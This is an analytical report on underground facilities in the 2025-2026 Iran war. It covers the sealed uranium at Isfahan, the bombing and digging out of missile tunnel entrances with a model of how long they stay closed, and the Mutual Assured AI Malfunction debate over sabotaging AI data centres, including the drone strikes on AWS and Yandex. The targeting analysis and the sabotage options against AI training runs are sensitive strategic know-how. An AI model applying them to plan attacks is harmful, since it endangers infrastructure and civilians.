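Uranium hexafluoride, which centrifuges enrich as a gas, is solid at room temperature and can be stored in sealed cylinders without power or ventilation. An amount containing 200 kilograms of uranium would fill only about 60 litres, although safe storage requires dividing it among many small cylinders. There is no public evidence that the missiles damaged it, so closing the entrances only delayed Iran's access.

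The tunnels may contain an enrichment plant as well as a store. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit it the next day, when the war began. Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels, as do Albright and colleagues. Iran said in February 2026 that the plant had been attacked. But the IAEA still does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran's Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026) adds that Iran has withheld the design plans.

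If a plant is there and was close to starting, closing the entrances affected the plant much more than it affected the uranium, because crews could not have brought in centrifuges.

### Iran buries its own entrances

The tunnels have three known entrances, which analysts call northern, middle and southern. In the months before January 2026, Iran worked mainly on the northern one, strengthening it and adding chicanes, which are staggered barriers that keep a missile from flying straight in. There was very little activity at the southern entrance.

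That changed in late January, as American pressure on Iran grew. In *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Complex*, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2026) compared satellite images from 24 and 29 January. The door of the middle entrance was visible in the first, but soil had completely blocked it by the second. Construction vehicles were also burying the southern entrance, and six loaded dump trucks were on the road to the tunnels. They took this as preparation for another attack, since Iran had also buried entrances before the American strikes of June 2025. The northern entrance was still open, with vehicles beside it, and they thought it plausible that Iran was moving equipment into the mountain.

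The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) also describes regular vehicle activity around the tunnel entrance, and a letter of 6 February in which the agency asked to check the uranium. Iran refused the same day. Al Jazeera published a satellite photograph from later that month that shows tunnel entrances covered with soil. The new war began on 28 February.

Soil in a tunnel mouth absorbs blast that would otherwise travel down the tunnel, and it delays soldiers who come to seize or destroy what is inside. Filling the entrance costs very little, and a storage site, unlike a working plant, loses nothing by being shut. Iran could tolerate the closure caused by the American missiles, and when it expected another attack, it blocked the entrances more thoroughly itself.

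By June 2026 Iran had apparently gone further and was collapsing tunnels and laying mines at the access points to its uranium, according to a CNN report relayed in *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026). The claim came from American intelligence sources, and commercial satellites could hardly confirm it, since mines and collapses inside a mountain don't show from above. The sources thought the work would make the uranium harder to remove or destroy, and could help Iran claim that it, too, couldn't reach the material.

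A blocked entrance can therefore help either government, depending on what each wants at the time. In June 2025 the United States wanted to keep Iran away from the uranium, and the damaged entrances helped. By June 2026 it wanted the uranium destroyed or out of the country, and the same entrances, which Iran had blocked with soil and perhaps mines, were in the way. The attackers had no such problem at Natanz, because broken centrifuges are useless to Iran even if American aims change, and Iran can't repair them by clearing a tunnel.

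### Whether anyone can reach the uranium

Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that normal inspections were "legally untenable and materially impracticable". But at the agency's board meeting on 19 November 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany said its director general, Rafael Grossi, had repeatedly made clear that there was "no current technical reason" why inspectors could not enter the bombed sites, as Murphy reported. They accused Iran of stonewalling.

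Grossi was judging the damaged sites in general, and his inspectors haven't seen the tunnels. He is probably still right about Isfahan on the most important point, which is whether Iran could get to the uranium. Iran could clear soil that its own trucks had dumped, and it would know where it had put any mines. Clearing deliberately collapsed tunnels would take longer, perhaps the two or three months that North Korean crews needed at Punggye-ri, or more if Iran collapsed the tunnels farther in. Nobody has published an estimate for Isfahan.

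It is harder to tell whether the uranium is still there. The IAEA aims to detect within one month if a country diverts enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb, but by November it had gone seventeen months without checking the Isfahan stock. Before the war, it had verified all but 8 of the 440.9 kilograms. It now says it can't give the current size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. Its only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged nuclear power plant at Bushehr.

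The closed entrances make the tunnels easier to watch. Iran can't bring the cylinders out without digging, and satellite images are likely to show the machinery before they show any uranium. Ynet's *Iran’s 'insurance policy'?* (2026) reported little movement at Isfahan in early July, which suggests that Iran was not trying to remove the cylinders then. But the northern entrance was open in January, with vehicles coming and going, and nobody outside Iran has publicly shown what they were carrying. If they took uranium away, the tunnels Iran has been guarding hold less than its enemies think.

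## The 2026 war with Iran: entrances closed and dug out again

The largest test of closing tunnel entrances began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran's underground missile bases. For forty days they bombed the entrances and the roads leading to them, while Iranian crews dug the entrances out, sometimes with aircraft overhead. Iran's missile fire fell sharply within days but never stopped. By the end of May, more than seven weeks into a ceasefire, Iran had reopened most of the entrances. It needed to get its missiles out to use them, whereas it could leave its uranium sealed in at Isfahan.

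### Why the attackers bombed the entrances

Iranian officials call these bases "missile cities". Part of the idea came from North Korea, according to Nicole Grajewski of Sciences Po in Paris. She told the Financial Times, in an article reprinted by The Irish Times, that Amir Ali Hajizadeh was impressed by the underground silos he saw there. Hajizadeh ran Iran's missile force, including its construction work, until Israel killed him in 2025. He concluded that a country with bases like these might not need air defences.

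Most Iranian missiles travel on trucks, which have to drive out through a tunnel mouth to fire, as at the Scud tunnels. Iran tried to avoid this at a base near Khormuj, in the south, where analysts believe it dug nine silos into a mountainside and laid rails to carry missiles to them. But Iran has largely abandoned firing from underground because silos are hard to reuse, according to the imagery analyst Decker Eveleth in a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima in the first week of the war.

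A missile truck on the open road is hard to find, but a base has buildings, roads and entrances that are visible in satellite images. The Pentagon and the Israeli military had spent years locating the bases. Sam Lair, a missile analyst then at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, thought Iran had given up the trucks' main advantage by putting them in tunnels.

Analysts said in March that the attackers bombed entrances instead of the halls behind them because Iran had dozens of bases and the United States had few bombs that could penetrate deep underground. Israel Hayom's *Iran retains access to most underground 'missile cities'* (2026), summarising a New York Times report, adds that American planners were keeping some of these bombs back for possible wars with China or North Korea. The shortage probably explains the choice of targets at the shallower bases. But many of the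 missiles lie beneath hundreds of metres of rock, according to Gulf News, and no number of conventional penetrators would have reached those.

The attackers were also short of time. The United States fired more than 1,300 Patriot interceptors during the war, about two years' production. Keeping missiles underground for a week reduced the number that had to be shot down that week.

### Launches fall by 86 percent

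Iran fired more than 500 missiles in the first few days. On 4 March US Central Command said that launches had dropped 86 percent in four days. Lair later put the rate during the most intense fighting at a few dozen a day.

Satellite images from those days fit the idea that blocked tunnels helped. At a base near Isfahan, an undamaged launcher was on the road on 1 March, beside a crater where a bomb had apparently missed it. By the next day, heavy bombs had hit several entrances to the same base. A tunnel mouth north of Tabriz appeared to have collapsed, and bombs had struck the entrance and roads of a base near Kermanshah. Lair could not tell from the images whether the bombs had closed the Isfahan entrances.

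Iran's missile launches may also have declined for reasons other than the strikes on its tunnels. The attackers kept surveillance aircraft over some bases and struck when they saw movement, and near Shiraz they destroyed several launchers that had driven out into a canyon but not yet fired. Iran had moved some launchers out before the war, and crews in hiding may have fired less often to avoid being found. Analysts also thought Iran might be saving its most powerful missiles in case the regime was about to fall. A country that fires its largest salvos first will also show a steep decline in launches after a few days, even if nobody bombs its tunnels.

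Public figures don't separate these causes. Blocking tunnels and hunting launchers also reinforced each other, since a base with fewer open exits is easier to watch. But later estimates, described below, suggest that Iran kept well over half its launchers. If so, most of the launchers that stopped firing in March were trapped, hiding or waiting rather than destroyed.

### Digging under fire

The attackers never completely stopped launches from the bases. A resident of Yazd, a desert city with a missile complex in the granite mountains above it, told the Financial Times that Iran kept launching until just before the ceasefire. Someone in Kermanshah province described launches from sites "only a few hours after" they were bombed. Two people close to the regime gave similar accounts, and one of them added that no bomber could do much to a facility more than 70 metres down.

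The insiders had a strong motive to boast, but the residents had less of one, and independent analysts noticed the same pattern. Grajewski offered three explanations for missile launches from bases that had just been bombed: fast digging, fast repair of the launch equipment, or decoys that had drawn the bombs. A launcher could also have left by an entrance the attackers had missed, or have been outside all along. A launch a few hours after a raid therefore proves that the raid didn't shut the base, but not that anyone cleared a collapsed tunnel in that time.

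But crews were certainly digging during the war. In the fullest account of the campaign against the tunnels, CNN reported that Iran excavated entrances "at great peril" and that American and Israeli aircraft often struck the digging machines. Gulf Daily News, which carried CNN's report, says the digging let Iran keep firing throughout the war, though at a much lower rate.

How well the attackers could keep a base shut depended partly on its location. Eveleth said that drones could circle over bases near Iran's western border and hit launchers as they came out, but that suppressing bases deeper inside the country was harder and took "a lot of continuous operations".

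### Fifty of sixty-nine

Satellite images from 10 April, two days after the ceasefire took effect, show a front-end loader on top of the rubble blocking a tunnel near Khomeyn, with dump trucks waiting beside it. They also show more machines at work in Tabriz. In a Telegraph article, reposted by SarkariForms as *Iran digging for buried missile launchers*, Lair explains what the bases were for: "you eat the first attack, dig yourself out and then launch again."

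By CNN's count, published at the end of May, the attackers had hit 69 tunnel entrances at 18 underground missile facilities, and Iran had reopened 50 of them, or 72 percent. Iran had also filled nearly all the craters in the roads and repaved the road at two sites. At the Dezful base in the south-west, four of five entrances were open by 12 May, according to L'Orient Today's *Iran has cleared most tunnel entrances at its missile facilities* (2026). Israel had already bombed the base in June 2025.

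Timur Kadyshev, a missile researcher at the University of Hamburg, contrasted the expensive weapons that closed the tunnels with the means of opening them, saying "it's just bulldozers." This is fair about the rubble, but Iran also lost machines and probably drivers, and for forty days it could fire only a fraction of its arsenal.

### A model of closing and reopening

How much digging helps depends on how often the attacker comes back. Suppose that crews reopen a closed entrance at an average rate r and that the attacker closes an open one at an average rate c, both measured per day. Let p be the share of the time that the entrance is open. Only an open entrance can close, so closings happen p × c times a day on average. Reopenings happen (1 − p) × r times a day. Over a long campaign the two must balance, because nobody can close an entrance twice without someone opening it in between. Setting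 them equal gives

p = r/(r + c)

Suppose digging out an entrance takes two days on average, and the entrance then stays open for an average of four days before the next bomb closes it. Then r is 1/2, c is 1/4, and the entrance is open two-thirds of the time. These figures are illustrative, since neither side has published averages. The four days are counted from the reopening. If bombs instead fell exactly every four days and digging always took two days, the entrance would be open only half the time.

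The result depends only on the ratio of c to r, so making the digging take four times as long helps the attacker as much as bombing four times as often. That is a strong reason to attack bulldozers. A bulldozer is cheap compared with a guided bomb, but if losing it delays the work by several days, hitting it may save the attacker several raids on the tunnel.

Most of the bases have more than one way out. If any one of n entrances is enough to keep a base working, and each opens and closes independently of the others, then the whole base is shut for a share of the time equal to

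(c/(r + c))^n

With the same rates and five entrances, as at Dezful, this is (1/3)^5, or 0.4 percent, which is about four hours in a forty-day war. The table shows how the answer changes with other rates. The digging time in the last row is based on CNN's count, as explained below.

| Average time to dig out an entrance | Average time before the attacker closes it again | Share of the time one entrance is open | Share of the time all five are shut |
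|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 4 days | 67% | 0.4% |
| 2 days | 1 day | 33% | 13% |
| 8 days | 4 days | 33% | 13% |
| 2 days | 7 hours | 13% | 51% |
| 38 days | 4 days | 10% | 61% |

If each entrance takes two days to dig out, the attacker would have to hit it again within about seven hours of its reopening to keep a five-entrance base shut even half the time. That is close to what Eveleth meant by continuous operations, and it requires aircraft or drones that stay nearby.

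Assuming that entrances close and reopen independently favours the defender. Real raids hit several entrances at once, as at Isfahan on the second or third day of the war, and a base may not have enough machines to dig at five places. In the worst case for Iran, a raid closes all five entrances every fourth day and the crew can clear only one, which takes two days. The base is then shut half the time instead of 0.4 percent of it, so more entrances help much less unless the base also has enough crews to dig them out.

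The model also assumes that rates are constant, that the tunnels connect inside the mountain, and that one open entrance is as good as five. None of these assumptions is quite true. Repeated bombing can loosen the slope above an entrance and make each repair slower than the last. With a single exit, launchers must leave one at a time, and the attacker's aircraft have only one spot to watch. The formula describes whether a launcher can leave, and probably overstates how freely Iran could fire.

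CNN's count allows a rough check of the two-day figure. Once the bombing stops, c is zero, and the share of entrances still blocked after t days should be e^(−rt). After about seven weeks, 19 of the 69 entrances, or 28 percent, were still blocked. If all 69 were blocked when the ceasefire began, the average time to dig one out was about 38 days, 19 times the illustrative two days. Some had reopened before then, which would make the average for the rest longer.

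The likely explanation is that Iran prioritized some entrances over others. A commander who needs a way out sends the digging machines to the tunnel that is easiest to clear, and leaves badly collapsed ones for later or abandons them. That would also explain why launches fell so far but never stopped, as a few priority entrances reopened within hours or days while many others stayed shut until the ceasefire. An attacker who judged the campaign by the number of blocked entrances would have overestimated its success.

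### Destroyed, or only buried

Estimates of Iran's losses shrank as Iran reopened its tunnels. The Israeli military said it had destroyed three-quarters of Iran's missile launchers by 7 March. In April, US intelligence thought around half were intact. By early May, it estimated that 70 percent of the launchers were intact, along with 70 percent of the pre-war missile stock.

The first figure may have been too high, and CNN reported that Iran was also replacing launchers. But buried launchers probably explain part of the difference. They could not fire in March, so they were easy to count as losses, and crews recovered them by clearing the tunnels.

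According to the May assessments, which the New York Times obtained, Iran had regained access to about 90 percent of its underground storage and launch facilities, which the analysts now called "partially or fully operational". Iran could also use 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the oil the world consumes. The 90 percent figure for whole facilities is higher than CNN's figure for individual entrances, which would be expected if most bases need only one open entrance.

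The number of missiles is less certain. Experts told CNN that about 1,000 remained in the underground sites. That would be 70 percent of the pre-war stock only if Iran had started with about 1,400, but analysts in March spoke of thousands. The intelligence figure included cruise missiles and missiles stored elsewhere, which may explain some of the gap.

Senior American officials described the result very differently. In April President Trump said Iran's missiles were "just about used up or beaten", according to a Pentagon article republished by the US Air Force's Air University (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the missile programme "functionally destroyed". That may have fairly described some bases on the day of the ceasefire, when their entrances were still blocked, but it was wrong as a forecast. After the intelligence figures came out, a White House spokeswoman said that anyone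 who thought Iran had rebuilt its military was delusional or speaking for the Revolutionary Guards, the force that runs the missile bases. The Pentagon did not answer CNN's specific questions about the tunnels.

Hegseth had also made a more careful claim. Mediaite's *Satellite Imagery Shows Iran's Speedy Recovery After US Strikes* quotes him telling Iran in April that it would be digging out its remaining launchers and missiles "with no ability to replace them". He was right about the digging but wrong about Iran's ability to make replacements. Without new production, the closures would have mattered more, because each missile Iran dug out and fired would have permanently reduced its stock.

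The factories recovered sooner than he implied. By the end of May, US intelligence thought that Iran had restarted drone production, and an American official said that it had "exceeded all timelines" for rebuilding (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). In July, Ran Kochav, a former commander of Israel's air defences, said of the Iranians, "They refilled their stockpiles." He was quoted in a Wall Street Journal investigation, which The Jerusalem Post summarised in *Iran reportedly fixing sites bombed by US, Israel faster than anticipated*. The investigation found repairs at a company near Tehran that reportedly helps make missile parts. It also found newly dug entrances and a paved road at a base near Kangavar that bombs had wrecked in March. But Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst now at King's College London, thought that plants making advanced materials such as carbon fibre could take months or years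 to rebuild, though Iran might have a store of these parts underground.

Press TV's *Beneath the surface* (2026) went further in September, describing the underground complexes as built to keep producing missiles during a war as well as to store them. This is weak evidence, because Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster. If the claim is true, Iran has a new problem, because an underground missile factory depends on its surface connections far more than a store does.

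Whether the campaign worked depends on what the attackers wanted to do with the time it gained. Lair called sealing the missile force underground a tactical success that could still end in strategic failure without an achievable war aim. During the bombing, it kept many missiles from being fired at the defenders. But the bases preserved most of the force for the next round of fighting, which came three months after the ceasefire.

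### Bridges and roads

Heavy fighting resumed on 8 July. CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Complete Another Round of Strikes Against Iran* (2026) reports that American forces hit about 90 targets that day, including air defences and storage sites for missiles and drones. This phase of the war was mostly over control of the Strait of Hormuz. An analyst quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US enters new normal of increased strikes against Iran* said the fighting was not yet as intense as at the start of the war.

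Some of the July strikes landed much farther from the tunnel mouths. Over two days they damaged at least six bridges and a tunnel around the port of Bandar Abbas, apparently to cut off the Revolutionary Guard bases there from the rest of the country, according to The Journal. Another strike hit a railway junction to the west, and others destroyed a maritime communications tower.

Cutting roads this far from the bases can affect several bases at once, and a bridge may be harder to replace than rubble is to clear. But it doesn't stop the missiles already at the coast, and civilians use the same roads, as the traffic jams after the strikes showed. Iran also repaired some of this damage quickly. An Israeli military official told the Wall Street Journal that Iran had restored one destroyed bridge within days.

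American strikes began again around 1 September after a further pause. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that US stocks of advanced interceptors were by then running down. Iran used the quieter autumn to build. A BBC investigation, reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Satellite Images Reveal New Construction Near Iran Missile Sites* (2026), found that satellite images from November showed digging and new buildings at the Garmdareh base near Tehran and the Shahroud base farther east, along with repairs at damaged bases. *Construction Of Iran's "Eagle 44" Underground Airbase Hasn't Stopped Despite War* (Ellis-Jones, 2026) found that work also continued at an air base with underground hangars, where crews had cleared away the wreckage from earlier strikes.

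### Pickaxe Mountain

The most closely watched construction is at Pickaxe Mountain, a little over a mile from the ruined enrichment plant at Natanz. It has two tunnel complexes up to 100 metres down in granite. Since 2020 Iran has talked of doing nuclear work there, but it has never let the IAEA in and says no such work is under way now. Israeli and American officials told the Wall Street Journal in July that Iran had moved thousands of centrifuges into the mountain in the autumn of 2025, after the bombing of Fordow and Natanz. That would explain some of the record construction Bermudez found there.

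Iran prepared these entrances for an attack, as it had at Isfahan. Ynet reported from satellite images that by 22 April Iran had blocked the two eastern entrances with soil to keep vehicles out. Work evidently continued elsewhere on the site, since an image from another satellite shows vehicles at a tunnel entrance on 21 June.

Trump has threatened the mountain since July. He told a radio interviewer that it was a possible target for "a nice big fat shot right near the front door", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *What is Pickaxe Mountain*. In early November he said that dealing with it would take an hour. On 26 November he said the United States would "absolutely" hit it if large-scale attacks resumed, but that he had seen no real activity there lately. As of 27 November, nobody had reported a strike on it.

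An hour may well be enough to collapse a tunnel entrance. The effect would depend on what is inside. If the centrifuges are in crates, closing the entrance delays Iran until crews dig it out, which took from hours to a couple of months at the missile bases. If some centrifuges are already spinning, losing power could wreck them, as it probably did at Natanz, but a strike on the entrance might not cut the power. If the halls are unfinished, crews would have to clear the entrance before they could bring in concrete and machinery.

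In *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*, Croucher (2026) argues that uncertainty protects the site more than granite does. He expects that after a strike, Washington would be unable to verify its success, would worry that something had survived, and would argue about it, as it did over Fordow. He is right that this would happen, but Washington would be unable to verify the strike because of the granite.

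### A new site between Natanz and Isfahan

Iran is also tunnelling into a mountain near Behjatabad, about 62 kilometres from both Pickaxe Mountain and the Isfahan nuclear site. Analysts agree on most of what the satellite images show. Building began in December 2025 or January 2026 and continued through the war. By November there was a perimeter wall, several checkpoints and a place that looked suited to storing explosives for the digging. *A New UGF Near Isfahan* (Lair, 2026) counts five planned tunnel entrances and estimates from the shape of the mountain that the halls could be 150 metres down, or 200 or more if the tunnels turn towards its centre. The deeper estimate is at least twice the depth of Fordow.

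The builders started tunnelling on the western side of the mountain but gave up after a few months. Lair noticed that the spoil from those tunnels was red, while the spoil from the later ones is grey and gold, and suspects that the rock on the western side was bad for tunnelling.

Analysts disagree about the purpose. Lair guesses that the site is a missile base, because its location and tunnel mouths resemble those of other bases. The Institute for Science and International Security points to the unusual speed of the work and says that a nuclear purpose "cannot be ruled out" (quoted in Cook, 2026, *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*). The two readings are compatible, since both are tentative, but Lair's is better supported. He compares the site with known bases, whereas any government that expected more bombing would have reason to work fast, whatever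 the site was for.

The surface buildings should eventually show who is right. A missile base needs garages and buildings where crews check missiles before use, while an enrichment plant needs a large power supply and equipment to cool and ventilate its halls. By mid-November, Iran had built none of the missile buildings. Until it builds one set or the other, an attacker can't tell whether closing the entrances for a week would stop anything important.

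## AI data centres become military targets, 2025 to 2026

In 2026, shortly after drones damaged large data centres in the Gulf and in Russia, two governments began looking at putting AI computers under earth or rock, as Iran had done with its missiles and centrifuges. An American strategy paper of March 2025 had already discussed the idea that states might attack one another's AI projects, and predicted that burial would be impractical.

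### Why anyone would bury a computer

A data centre is a building full of computers, with equipment to power and cool them. Those that train leading AI systems hold huge numbers of specialised chips and cost billions of dollars. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, attributes their vulnerability to their size, fixed locations and interdependent systems. Data centres have averaged about 100,000 square feet (9,300 square metres), nearly twice the area of the hall at Fordow, and those built for AI can be much larger.

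Some owners would bury computers to protect them in an ordinary war. Data centres now run payments, maps and government services, so an enemy gains something by hitting them even if they do no advanced AI work. A few metres of earth and concrete might be enough against small drones. A government racing for an AI advantage might instead want to bury its computers to stop a rival from ending the race by force. That rival could use its heaviest bombs, and also cyberattacks, which rock does not stop.

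### The case for mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument that states will attack AI projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI at the time. They call the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction".

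The argument supposes that one state is about to build superintelligence alone, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If that state keeps control of the AI, it may gain weapons that let it dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, the AI may threaten everyone. Its rivals are in danger either way, so they will try to disable the project before it succeeds. They can expect to manage this because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. Each government can foresee this, so none tries to build superintelligence alone.

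The means of sabotage form an escalation ladder. Covert operations, such as degrading a training run, are near the bottom, and open cyberattacks are higher. Physical strikes on data centres are the second-highest rung, below only wider hostilities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which discusses MAIM at length, notes that Hendrycks and colleagues treat such strikes as a last resort.

*Refining MAIM*, an April 2025 essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recalls an earlier proposal for an international agreement to halt dangerous AI development. Its signatories would be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter by airstrike" to enforce it. MAIM in its simplest form requires no such agreement, only that governments understand the danger they are in.

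The strategy works only while rivals can reach the computers. The paper argues that states would not bury them because doing so would be slow and costly and would make cooling hard. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) likewise say that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily. They also want governments to avoid hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the strategy also calls for data centres in rural areas, where an attacker could hit them without killing civilians.

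Delay is probably a better argument against building underground than heat or cost. Money and engineering can solve a cooling problem, but a government that expects superintelligence in two years can't spend five years tunnelling. Tunnelling is still an option for a government that expects a long race. Iran built Fordow over several years while American intelligence watched, and nobody bombed it until almost sixteen years after it became public.

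### Would the threat deter anyone?

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published one of the first replies. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argued that a credible threat of sabotage might still fail to deter, because a state that continues its AI programme and is attacked loses much the same as it would by giving the programme up.

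A simple calculation, which is not RAND's, shows how much this matters. Suppose a government values winning the race at V, would spend C on trying, and gives its project a chance q of surviving sabotage. If the saboteur can do no worse than wreck the project, trying is worth qV − C on average, while stopping gains nothing and costs nothing. The government should therefore try whenever

q > C/V

If a state thinks winning the AI race is worth twenty times the cost of racing (an invented figure), a 5 percent chance that its computers survive is enough to justify racing. Burying the computers would raise that chance and make racing more attractive.

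Hendrycks and Khoja reply that hardening uses up resources the racing state would otherwise spend on research. That is true, but it only raises the cost, C. If burial doubled the cost in this example, the government would need a 10 percent chance of success instead of 5 percent, and it would probably expect a buried project to do better than that. The escalation ladder gives them a stronger answer, because rivals can threaten more than the project. They also concede that MAIM may not stop a state determined to race, but they think it would still be useful because it would slow that state down and show everyone what it was doing.

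RAND's researchers also doubt that the threat is credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (early 2026), Mazarr says neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja had argued that a saboteur has easier options, because security at most AI companies is lax and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

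An attack on the whole industry may have to hit hundreds of targets, but stopping one training run could require hitting only a few sites. The objection is therefore weaker against a narrow attack, though it should grow stronger over time. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that more efficient algorithms, better hardware and training spread over many places will eventually make big data centres unnecessary for pushing AI past its current frontier. An attacker would then have to find more sites and would gain less from hitting each one.

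### Knowing when to strike

A state also has to detect the danger in time to act. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers in August 2025 that MAIM depends on rivals observing each other's progress, which is much harder than its proponents admit. Rivals can see chips and buildings, but they may miss a sudden advance in capability and be caught unprepared. Abecassis warned that if AI systems began improving themselves without human help, the decisive phase might last days or weeks, leaving no time to respond.

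Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and each generation designs the next. On speed, they say most projections have this taking months or years to produce superintelligence. On visibility, they think governments could agree on data centre inspections and ways to verify where chips are. They add that a red line can be vague and still work, noting that American generals have threatened a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks without defining how destructive they must be.

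In their April 2025 essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether there will be a decisive moment, since the United States and China seem to be only months apart. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and to reach some fields years before others. If so, no single step would justify a war, and a government waiting for an obvious moment to act would never find one. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, think a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an insurmountable one.

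Nobody can settle that disagreement yet, but a planner has to act on one view or the other. A vague red line suits cyberattacks on a power grid because everyone notices a blackout. An intelligence recursion could take place inside a building without any change visible from above. After the bombing of Fordow, American agencies that had studied the site for fifteen years could not say for certain what damage their own bombs had done, and it would be harder still to judge how far a rival's software has advanced.

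### The danger of making it a habit

The most serious objection is that MAIM could start the war it is meant to prevent. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues described two powers watching each other with near-paranoid intensity, each ready to attack on ambiguous evidence, and called this "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". *Against racing to AGI* adds that better computer security could make matters worse. If AI projects became very hard to sabotage by hacking or other covert means, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, and firing missiles at a nuclear power's data centre risks nuclear war.

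Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race, and that states would fear one another's AI projects even without the proposals. They add that agreed steps of escalation at least give states options short of war. This is a fair answer to anyone who blames MAIM for the tension, but a weaker answer to the missile problem, because the lower steps are useful only if covert sabotage continues to work.

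The threat also gives a defender a reason to harden, disperse and hide its computers, which would weaken the threat. Critics at RAND recommend doing this. Mazarr argues that the Cold War was stable because each side knew it could not destroy the other's forces in a first strike, so AI infrastructure should also be able to absorb an attack. He recommends measures including concealment, dispersal, active defences, hardened sites and spare capacity, along with a mutual promise not to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry, and recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient.

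Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state that hardens its AI development while refusing to negotiate has shown that it is belligerent, and that other states could then justifiably consider stronger measures. The same tunnel would therefore reassure people at RAND and alarm proponents of MAIM. The Cold War comparison is imperfect for both sides, because a missile in a silo protects a country by surviving to retaliate, while an AI project that survives in a tunnel keeps working towards what its rivals fear.

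### Drones in the Gulf

The first attacks came early on Sunday 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers over the internet. Another drone landed near an AWS facility in Bahrain and damaged it. Iranian state media said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to expose such centres' role in American military and intelligence work.

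w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* reports that AWS first said "objects" had caused sparks and a fire, which led to a temporary power shutdown, and only later confirmed the drone strikes. By late Monday, according to Fortune (2026), the company had listed structural damage, disrupted power delivery and, in some places, water damage from putting out the fires.

404 Media reported that AWS advised customers to carry out their disaster plans and restore their systems from backups in other parts of the world, "ideally in Europe". AWS expected a prolonged recovery because of the physical damage (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026).

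Some of the damage was permanent. AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, groups of data centres with separate power and cooling, so that one accident should not stop the whole region. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that on 15 September the company gave up on restoring data held only in one of its three UAE zones. The Bahrain region was effectively offline. AWS said the damage in Bahrain had spread over several zones and exceeded what its services were designed to withstand (InfoQ, *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones*, 2026). In March it had reported one damaged facility in Bahrain, so either the early account was incomplete or later attacks added to the damage.

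Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, describes the result as permanent data loss in both countries. AWS said most customers nevertheless resumed operations in other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach.

Much of the initial disruption came through the buildings' utilities and fire protection. A power cut stops even undamaged computers, and water can ruin machines that the fire never reached. AWS has not said how much each kind of damage contributed to the outage. But a power cut alone does not normally erase stored data, so the permanent losses probably came from equipment destroyed by blast, fire or water. If that is right, a layer of concrete and earth over the computer halls might have saved the data but not kept the service running.

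An outage of more than six months is longer than North Korea took to reopen its nuclear test tunnel or Iran took to reopen most of its missile bases. Data centres are not necessarily harder to repair than tunnels, however. Iran urgently needed its missiles, whereas AWS could serve its customers from Europe while the war continued. A government with most of its best chips at one site could not move its work as easily.

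On the MAIM escalation ladder, a strike on a data centre is one of the last steps before wider hostilities. In the Gulf, war had already begun, and hitting a data centre did little to escalate it. The same sequence could occur between larger powers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war. Judging by the Gulf, American and Chinese data centres could become targets in such a war even if neither government thought superintelligence was close.

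### Ukraine hits Russia's supercomputers

In the second week of October 2026, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to Yandex, often described as Russia's Google. The Council on Foreign Relations described the attack as retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. Russians had trouble sending email, making payments and finding their way around. According to headlines collected in The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026), diabetes patients lost access to apps that monitor their blood sugar, and replacing the damaged equipment could take months. Later that month, drones attacked an unfinished data centre of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and facilities of the federal tax service.

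The sites Ukraine struck housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which run on Nvidia A100 chips. Russia can't easily buy more of these American-designed chips. Iran could repair most of the damage to its missile bases with bulldozers, but burned chips have to be replaced. A country under sanctions therefore has good reason to put at least its chips under cover.

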